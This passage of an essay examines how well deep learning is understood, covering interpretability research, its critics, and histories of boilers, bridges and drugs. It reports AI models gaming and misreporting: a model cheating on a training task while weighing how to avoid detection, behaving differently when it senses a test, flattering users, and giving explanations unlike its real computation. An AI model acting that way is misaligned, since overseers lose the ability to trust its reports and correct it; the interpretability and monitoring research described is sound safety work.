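A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs, which trace how features raise or lower one another on a single prompt. To make a graph, they build a replacement model in which features take the place of most of the neurons. The features don't capture all of the original model's activity, so each graph also includes "error nodes" for the rest. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. An attribution graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it on that model.

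Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, it answered Sacramento.

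### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One makes a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced the graph for that conversation, they found the same two routes as before. They think the model learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them, and that its explanations imitate the ones people write.

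The feature for 6 plus 9 also became active when nobody had asked for a sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A mechanism they had found in plain arithmetic let them predict the model's output in a very different kind of text.

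Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They write that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person usually needs an hour or two to work out the overall picture for one prompt, and checking it can take longer.

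Most of this research is about what a trained model computes, and it explains less about why training succeeds. Nanda's group could explain why the modular addition network came to use the trigonometric method. Weight decay favors small parameters, and that method needs smaller ones than memorizing does. Claude's graph doesn't explain why training produced two routes for addition. Knowing a mechanism helps researchers predict how a model will behave under new conditions only if the model still relies on that mechanism there. Researchers can check the small network on all 12,769 possible inputs, but they can't check Claude on every possible input.

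### Can interpretability succeed?

People worried about AI safety mostly want to know how models will behave in untested situations. Amodei hoped they could learn this from interpretability, through something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable version within 5 to 10 years, but he also expected extremely powerful AI as early as 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between the two. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He cited as a promising sign an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools.

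A month later, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott argued against the whole approach in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that a whole network has a short description. If a paragraph could explain terabytes of weights, they argue, a far smaller program could probably do the network's job. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are. They point out that meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule in the atmosphere.

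They also think the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results, including doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

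Even if they are right about whole networks, a single ability can have a short explanation, as Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 does. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an interpretability method that works on a quarter of prompts offers little reassurance about rare but disastrous failures.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which they call a top-down approach. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns without trying to trace every step that produces them. In practice this is fairly similar to weakening a toxic persona feature.

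Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the modular addition network and now leads DeepMind's interpretability team, has moved in a similar direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he, Lewis Smith and others on the team announced that they had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as their focus. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge their methods by measured results. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had been influenced by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, which they could do without knowing how it recognized tests, its misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%.

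Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research but think it is far behind. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way to, and that they would still recommend this. But they guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be. They don't explain how they arrived at these fractions, so readers can learn little from them except that Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic.

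Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a small language model that kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. That fits the error, since September 11 comes after September 9. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he and Soares point out that such a fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. They add that people who can read what an AI is thinking can't necessarily make it think what they want.

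### The 2027 goal in December 2026

AI models now do much of the interpreting. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Claude model. The first copy turns a snapshot of the original model's activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt snapshot more accurate. After training, the rebuilt snapshots captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activity.

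This is better than asking a model to explain itself, because a description that leaves out something important makes the snapshot harder to rebuild. But a description can still be partly false. For a text about a historical dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentioned. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions.

The method has already been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, which led the researchers to faulty training examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers had not. Anthropic also used the method on Claude Mythos Preview after it cheated on a training task, and found signs that the model had been considering how to avoid detection. In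 a separate test, AI agents that could read the descriptions were better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents that couldn't.

Other tools are developing quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which picks out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

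Interpretability findings also appear in system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings from inside the model to look for signs that it thought it was being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, these readings linked this belief to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

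That number is worrying but hard to interpret. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little idea of whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the model's good test results. Amodei has acknowledged a related problem with his company's reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

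The attacks on real systems during Anthropic's evaluations are the strongest evidence that the company hasn't reached its goal. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its later investigation couldn't identify a single root cause. It has since added tests aimed at this behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Those tests should catch the same problem if it returns, but Amodei's scan was supposed to find problems that nobody had seen before. 2027 is less than a month away, and Anthropic would need very rapid progress to meet the goal even by the end of that year. It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years, which ends between 2030 and 2035.

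In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Claude's arithmetic, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. He says it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as catching misbehavior as it happens and investigating its causes. Nanda's team made a similar decision a year earlier.

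Part of the reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model writes down less, its developers have to rely more on reading its internal activity, whether or not they can explain how it arises.

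## Steam boilers, bridges and medicines: earlier technologies that ran ahead of theory

Amodei begins his case for interpretability by calling today's ignorance of how AI works "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." LeCun had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from history in his reply to Rahimi, where he wrote that attacking deep learning for its lack of theory was like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, two founders of the physics of heat.

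LeCun was right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and physicists settled the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Thousands of people died in boiler explosions before anyone understood the cause. LeCun's other examples are more mixed. Radio did come before information theory, but it came about thirty years after Maxwell's equations, which had predicted radio waves. And as the economic historian Joel Mokyr points out, a society without advanced physics could not have built a nuclear reactor or an MRI machine. So LeCun's "almost always" is too strong, but invention has often come before theory.

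### Exploding boilers

Watt used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and campaigned against higher pressures because he expected explosions. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson tells the story in an article reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). After Watt's patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run, and Americans put them on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. A later historian put the deaths at about 3,270.

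The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

pressure × radius / thickness

A typical river boiler was 42 inches across and had walls of quarter-inch wrought iron, so steam at 110 psi put the iron under a stress of 9,240 psi. Good wrought iron breaks at around 50,000 psi, about five times that stress, but rivet holes and corrosion weakened the walls. Iron also loses most of its strength at red heat, which it could reach if the water fell too low to cover the metal above the fire.

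Steamboat boilers ran low on water mostly at the dock. The engine drove the pump that refilled the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did, while the crew kept the fire going to save time. Steamboat men knew that low water and explosions went together, but not why. One popular theory was that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Engineers fitted safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson blames the increase partly on owners and operators who overrode the devices, and partly on engineers who didn't understand what went on inside a boiler.

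After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society of scientists and craftsmen in Philadelphia, to investigate. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the investigators built a small boiler with glass walls to watch the water, and blew up others in an abandoned quarry. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, although many engineers believed the water turned instantly into explosive steam. They also showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. In the boilers' meltable safety plugs, steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy and changed how it behaved, a fault that was fixed by enclosing the alloy in a tube.

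Congress acted only after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing more than 150 people. The law it passed required inspections but didn't specify what inspectors should check, and boat owners paid the inspectors. A stricter law in 1852 required inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water barely expands when a wall gives way, so a boiler that fails this test leaks instead of exploding. The law also required an adequate supply of water to the boilers. Iron can overheat when the water runs low, and a cold test can't show what happens then.

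Historians disagree about how much the 1852 law achieved. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), John G. Burke described an unregulated system that failed until public outcry and scientific advice forced the government to step in. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, replied that travel on the western rivers was already getting safer before the law. They estimate that the average rate fell from more than 30 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–38 to about 9 in 1839–52 and about 2 in 1853–60. They credit much of the early improvement to anonymous craftsmen who made better parts. They also find that the law made a large difference, since the earlier trend would have led to more than twice as many explosions per mile after it. Better pumps and gauges spread at about the same time, so the law's exact share of the improvement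 is uncertain.

Burke's reformers still had a point, because explosions were killing many more people even though each mile traveled had become safer. Traffic on those rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, and the same estimates imply that yearly deaths rose from about 30 to about 240.

Thermodynamics contributed little to boiler safety. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880, when the theory was thirty years old. The US boiler law of 1852 covered only steamboats. Britain had enforced high standards, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson. The US had only about twice as many people, and its engineers had access to the same physics.

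In 1905, a boiler at the Grover Shoe Factory in Massachusetts exploded and killed 58 people. According to the New England Historical Society, inspectors had checked the inside of the boiler about a year before and the outside a month before. Inspection alone was evidently not enough, and ASME published its first code for building boilers in 1915.

Carnot's theory answered a different question: how much of its heat an engine can turn into work. The limit is

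1 − (temperature of the condenser / temperature of the steam)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 16% for steam at 100°C and 31% for steam at 180°C. This explained why hot, high-pressure steam was worth having and how much better an engine could get, but it couldn't tell anyone where a boiler would crack. The Franklin Institute's work was closer to the small, controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht asked for. It explained particular failures, without waiting for a general theory.

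### The bridge that was too slender

Bridge builders had far more theory than the early boilermakers, but some of their best-known designs collapsed. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its main span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than double the ratio for the George Washington Bridge of 1931. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge.

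The designers had allowed for wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge was strong enough for that. But a light, flexible deck can also twist. As it twists, the wind hits it at a new angle and can push it further in the direction it is already moving. If friction takes 3% off the size of each swing and the wind adds 1%, the motion dies away. If the wind adds 5%, each swing is 2% larger than the last, and after 100 swings the motion is seven times as large. On a heavy, stiff bridge, the wind adds less than friction removes, so a designer can ignore this effect without knowing it exists.

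Earlier bridge designers had guarded against the wind. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew of suspension bridges that the wind had wrecked, and he and his contemporaries added stiffening trusses and extra cables. He had no theory of wind-driven twisting and relied on a rule based on past failures. The rule worked so well that later engineers stopped thinking about the danger and gradually dropped the trusses from their designs to make bridges lighter and more elegant. Several bridges had oscillated in the wind before Tacoma Narrows was built, but its designer went ahead with his design anyway. The bridge that replaced it has stiffening trusses.

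Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker studied 143 structural accidents in 1977 and found the same pattern in other famous collapses. Brady lists them:

| Bridge | Failed | Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Britain | 1847 | Iron girder | Beams buckled sideways and twisted |
| Tay, Britain | 1879 | Truss | Wind load, among other causes |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Compressed members buckled |
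| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | Suspension | Wind set the deck in motion |
| Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Plates buckled because of small flaws and stresses from welding |

In each case engineers had followed an accepted method. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", in which a factor that hardly mattered in the early, smaller bridges became decisive as the design grew. Galileo knew a simple version of this problem. If a builder doubles every dimension of a stone column, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the cross-section, so the stress at its base doubles, and a large enough copy of a successful column will crush itself.

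The landmark bridge collapses came about thirty years apart, perhaps because a profession takes that long to forget why its rules exist. In *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004), the engineer Henry Petroski added footbridges to the series. London's Millennium Bridge had swayed alarmingly under pedestrians when it opened in 2000. But the interval may well be a coincidence, and these cases aren't typical of bridge failures. *Why do bridges fail*, from Engineers Ireland, discusses a database of American bridge failures in which the worst year by far was 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded.

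Petroski (1995) notes in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* that some of the most significant collapses happened during a period of great progress in structural analysis. More theory doesn't automatically make a design safer. Engineers who could calculate steady loads precisely had less reason to keep an old precaution against something their calculations left out.

### Medicines and intellectual debt

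Doctors have accepted not knowing how their treatments work for longer than engineers have accepted not knowing how their machines work. Surgeons adopted ether after a public demonstration in Boston in 1846, and researchers still can't fully explain how general anesthetics cause unconsciousness. Aspirin dates from 1897, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it stops the body from making certain substances involved in pain and inflammation. By 1995 researchers could see how aspirin changes the enzyme that helps make those substances.

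In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) uses aspirin to introduce the title term, which he applies to discoveries whose explanation comes later, if at all. He argues that such debt, like financial debt, can be well worth taking on, and that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He worries that machine learning spreads this kind of discovery to almost every field at once.

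Zittrain warns that unexplained answers may fail in unusual cases and may also interact with one another. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950, and nobody can test every combination. Even simple systems can clash. In 2011 one Amazon seller was setting the price of a biology book at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book passed $1.7 million. Zittrain accepts that people will keep using unexplained answers, but wants them to record where they rely on them and to investigate the dangerous ones first.

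In medicine, randomized controlled trials can partly substitute for knowing how a drug works. Researchers assign patients to the drug or a dummy pill by chance, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has thought of. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die on the dummy pill and 70 of 1,000 on the drug. Researchers can calculate, without using any chemistry, that a gap that large would arise less than 2% of the time if the drug did nothing.

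Trials matter most when a treatment's effect is hard to see. Mokyr (2002) observes in *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System* that nobody needs a careful study to choose between surgery with anesthesia and surgery without it. But in the late 18th century the Scottish doctor John Brown became internationally famous for treating patients with opium, alcohol and highly seasoned food, and his contemporaries had no good way to tell that these were bad treatments.

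What a trial can show depends on who takes part and what the researchers measure. A West German company began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and many women took it for morning sickness. It damaged embryos during a few weeks of early pregnancy, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations before the company withdrew it in November 1961. Nobody had run a proper trial in pregnant women. Even a perfect trial in other adults would have made the drug look good, because it would have missed the harm to embryos.

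Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration kept thalidomide off the American market without knowing how it harmed embryos. She found the applicant's evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. In 1962 Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster by requiring well-controlled studies to show that new drugs worked.

Knowing part of a mechanism can mislead people. Researchers learned that aspirin blocks two forms of an enzyme, one involved in pain and the other in protecting the stomach. The painkiller Vioxx blocked mainly the first and was easier on the stomach, but it also raised the risk of heart attacks. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a controlled trial confirmed this risk.

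### Why a recipe is hard to extend

The terms used by Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, help describe what these inventors lacked. He divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which describes regularities in nature, and prescriptive knowledge, which consists of recipes. He compares this to Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how. A technique's epistemic base is the propositional knowledge that supports it, which at a minimum is only the knowledge that the technique works.

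Mokyr argues that techniques tend to stop improving soon after they appear if people know little about why they work, because people can't easily adapt them to new circumstances. A recipe with 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million versions, and someone who knows why it works can rule out most of them without trying them. In 2010, for example, researchers identified cereblon as the protein that thalidomide binds to, and chemists have since designed other drugs that use the same protein to destroy chosen targets inside cells.

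A technology can work even when the theory behind it is false. Navigators found their way with Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes around the earth, and Ioffe and Szegedy developed batch normalization with a mistaken explanation of why it works.

Deep learning looks like a counterexample to Mokyr's theory, since builders have extended its techniques for more than a decade without a good explanation of why they work. This is partly because trial and error is much cheaper on a computer. Lourie's group tried 256 combinations of settings at each model size, whereas no boilermaker could have built 256 boilers to find the best one. Mokyr also counts any reliable regularity as propositional knowledge, even the direction of the trade winds. By that standard, scaling laws add considerably to the knowledge that deep learning rests on, although they don't explain why it works.

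### Is today's ignorance unprecedented?

Taken literally, Amodei's claim is wrong. Surgeons used ether without knowing how it worked, and farmers bred animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. In a footnote, Amodei himself lists economies, snowflakes and brain development as things people understand in principle but not in detail.

Deep learning seems unusual among technologies that worked before anyone could explain them. Pharmacologists struggled to explain aspirin because it acts on the human body, which nobody designed and which is hard to observe. AI companies make their models from scratch and can read every number in them, but they still can't explain most of what the models do. Animal breeding may be the closest precedent, although breeders never had a complete record of every cell in their animals. It is also unusual for one poorly understood product to write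 software, give medical advice and carry on a conversation.

A stronger objection to comparing AI with steam engines and bridges is that their builders knew a lot about their materials. Iron that held a certain weight one day would hold it the next. Doubling the thickness of a boiler wall halves the stress in it, so an engineer who was unsure could add more metal as a safety margin. Nobody knows of an equivalent margin for a language model, such as a quantity that a developer could double and be confident of halving the chance that the model deceives someone.

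Early boilermakers had a limited understanding of their materials. The Franklin Institute's tests of boiler metals, finished in 1837, were the first research of their kind in America, and engineers had little idea how corrosion weakened a boiler. The Tacoma Narrows collapse also shows that engineers can know their steel and loads very well and still miss the effect that destroys a bridge. Medicine is a better comparison for AI, because doctors have never worked with anything as predictable as iron. Even this comparison is limited, because patients share a biology that changes very little from one generation to the next.

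### When people could afford not to know

These technologies did the least damage when their failures stayed local. A boiler explosion could kill everyone nearby, but it didn't cause explosions in other cities. ASME notes that almost none of the thousands of explosions in the 19th century got much national or international attention. Their local scale helped society survive them, though it probably also delayed boiler laws. Thalidomide was worse because companies sold the same drug in dozens of countries, so one mistake harmed people in all of them.

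Fast feedback helped too. Nobody could overlook a burst boiler, and a surgeon knew within minutes whether ether had worked. With thalidomide, months passed between the dose and the birth, and doctors then had to link the birth defects to the drug. Asbestos took decades to cause cancer, by which time builders had put it in millions of buildings. Even quick feedback was useful only if people acted on it and remembered it. American factories kept using dangerous boilers for half a century after the steamboat law had shown that inspections could prevent explosions.

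Unlike boilers and bridges, patients sometimes behave differently because they are being tested, which is why doctors running a trial try to hide who is getting the real drug. The problem is worse if the subject has something to conceal. Amodei compares questioning a deceptive AI to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might tell you something but is obviously unreliable.

Machines have already passed tests in this way, though only because people programmed them to. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They passed the official laboratory tests for years, and researchers discovered the discrepancy only when they measured the exhaust during ordinary driving.

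## What the cases share, and whether a general theory is coming

In each of these cases people had a method that worked and some explanation of it, but they still missed something important.

| Case | What worked | Explanation on offer | What people could predict | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Faster training | Steadier inputs to each layer (wrong) | It would speed up most new networks | Unsteady inputs barely reduce the benefit |
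| Very large networks | Good results on new examples | A bias toward simple functions (partial) | Bigger networks usually do better | Error can rise and then fall again |
| Learning rates | Settings copied from small models | Partial theory | The best setting for a wider network | When the loss would spike |
| Scaling laws | Extending a curve | Several, none established | The final loss | Which abilities would appear, and when |
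| GPT-4o update | Training on user feedback | Reward signals that together favored approval | Good scores on existing tests | Flattery |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Teaching a narrow skill | A villainous persona from pretraining | The model would write insecure code | Malice on unrelated subjects |
| Interpretability | Tracing one calculation | Good for small networks, partial for large ones | The effect of changing a feature | Attacks on real systems |
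| Steam boilers | High-pressure engines | Exploding hydrogen (wrong), then overheated iron | Stress in a sound wall | Which boiler would burst |

In deep learning, averages such as the loss became predictable first, while specific abilities and behaviors mostly did not. This is partly because odd cases tend to cancel out when the loss is averaged over a huge number of tokens. Training also optimizes the loss directly, whereas GPT-4o's flattery was a side effect of optimizing something else.

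Having an explanation mattered less than one might expect. Scaling laws gave the best forecasts even though researchers don't agree on why they hold, and batch normalization worked even though the explanation given for it was wrong. The main exception is interpretability, where researchers used what they had learned about how Claude adds to change the year it predicted in a citation.

Boilermakers couldn't predict which boiler would burst, but unlike AI developers, they knew what the danger was, so inspectors could test for it. Thalidomide is closer to the deep learning cases because it caused a kind of harm that nobody had tested for.

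These cases are a biased sample, though, because people write about surprises, and methods that work as expected seldom get much attention. To find out how often researchers foresee results, someone has to ask them for predictions before the experiments are run.

### Experts against coin flips

Rahimi thought experts owed their intuitions to experience. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experience lets researchers predict a result. They took pairs of competing ideas, each pair from a single conference paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They described the ideas without the results and asked which had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks.

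The human judges were 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. They had written almost 19 papers each on average, and they spent about nine minutes on each prediction. For each of 45 pairs, Wen and colleagues took a majority vote of the five researchers on the pair's topic. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while guessing would give 50%.

The researchers didn't agree much with each other, either. Each sided with the majority 75% of the time on average, compared with the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins. Using only the best researcher on each topic raised the accuracy to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked the best researchers by their scores on the same pairs. The best of five coin flippers would average about 69% over nine pairs, so the 60% isn't evidence of skill.

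A language model did better on the same 45 pairs, getting 64.4% right. Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and let it look up earlier papers. On a full test set of 1,585 pairs, it got 77% right. Without the fine-tuning, it scored about 50%. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering gave only about 48%, perhaps because its reasoning was unsound. The version that worked had learned which ideas tend to win from outcomes alone, and Wen and colleagues call it a black box. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that cheap fine-tuned models match or beat frontier models.

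The human result is weaker evidence than it looks. Experts with a true accuracy of 60% would get 22 or fewer out of 45 right nearly one time in ten. These pairs were probably harder than average, since the model scored 13 points lower on them than on the full test. The study had no novice group, so it can't show that experience is useless. The experts also read summaries of other people's ideas without running anything, whereas a builder usually knows the system and can try a small version first. All the questions were about benchmark scores, so the study didn't test whether experts can predict how a model will behave.

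Experts outside deep learning can have poor foresight too. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes 15 experts who predicted which version of a web page would do better in a trial with real visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. Unlike Wen's researchers, they agreed strongly, so they seem to have shared a wrong theory.

Recent models can predict, to some extent, how changing a program will affect its results on ordinary problems. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The programs were for old machine learning competitions, with tasks like identifying dog breeds. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would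 rise or fall. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the size of the changes, though this ranged from 94% for spotting toxic comments to 39% for dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes. Bansal and colleagues didn't test any people, so their result isn't directly comparable with Wen's.

Running a small trial first also helps. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a model choose which of an AI research agent's candidate solutions to run in full. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the model chose by reasoning alone, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments.

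*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had 24 experts and a set of models design experiments for eight research tasks, seeing the results of each experiment before planning the next. On average, Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with less than half the computing time. This is a different skill from the one Wen studied. A researcher who guesses no better than chance can still make steady progress if experiments are quick and the score is clear, which is roughly how deep learning has advanced.

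### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues expect more than steady trial and error. Their April 2026 paper argues that a scientific theory is already emerging, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the mechanics of physics. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including networks without nonlinear functions.
- Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity, much as a gas is easier to describe than a dozen molecules.
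- Some overall quantities follow simple laws. Scaling laws are one example, and the edge of stability is another.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training. If builders double both the learning rate and the batch size and halve the number of steps, gradient descent on small batches often follows nearly the same path.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

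The work on infinite width shows how this kind of theory can go wrong and recover. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of a million units and divides the total by the square root of a million, which is 1,000. If every unit's output rises by just 0.001, the result rises by 1. In the limit of infinite width, the units hardly change during training, so the network just reweights the features it started with, like Rahimi and Recht's random cosines. Theorists worked out this case in detail, but real networks learn new features.

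If the network divides by a million instead, each unit has to change by 1, however wide the network is, so the features do change during training. This second limit led to the method for transferring a learning rate from a small network to a large one, which is still the theory's clearest practical success.

Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of what typically happens, rather than the worst-case guarantees of classical learning theory. They want to predict coarse quantities, such as the loss or the overall size of the changes in a layer, rather than individual parameters. They accept that the theory will fail for many small or specially constructed networks, but they expect it to solve ten open problems within a decade, including why the scaling exponents have the values they do.

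### Decades of trying

An obvious objection is that good researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have worked well only recently, that the field now has many more people and much better experiments, and that most sciences took decades to develop.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper makes a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer found few applications apart from the rules for scaling hyperparameters, and pointed out that people can also get those rules from experiments or a toy model. Engineers had told the reviewer that this kind of theory hadn't helped them with large language models.

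Three days later, the same reviewer published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had attributed the scaling rules to one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then discovered that they came from a line of research that had built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. The reviewer still doubted that anyone was close to explaining why large networks generalize, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn.

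In the discussion below another of the reviewer's posts, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, one commenter argued that physicists' tools explained very little about the sun until enough of the pieces were in place, so a deep learning theory that explains little today may still be on the right track. The reviewer answered that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from. Deep learning has scaling laws, which are like the known relationships between the mass and brightness of stars, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces a capable system.

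That seems a fair description of the current theory, but it doesn't show that the theory won't improve. The reviewer wants theoretical research to get more money and have more ambitious aims.

### Is the complexity in the model or in the data?

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a trained network has a short description, because the world it has learned about doesn't have one. Simon and colleagues partly agree. They write that a complete map of the world would have to be as big as the world, and that a useful theory must leave things out. They hope for "local theories" of particular parts of the process, which can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model.

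Other sceptics think researchers should be looking for a theory of data. No learning method can succeed on every possible kind of data. If a learner has to guess an unseen yes-or-no answer, every possible world where the answer is yes has an otherwise identical one where it is no. Networks must therefore owe their success to some helpful structure in real data. One commenter on *Quick Paper Review* takes theory's poor record on the best language models as a sign that the important structure is in the data.

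The reviewer replied that a rock can't learn from any data, so the learner must matter too. The random-label experiment supports both views. The same networks generalized from true labels but not from random ones, so a theory of the network alone can't explain the difference. But something about the networks and their training let them use the structure in the data with true labels.

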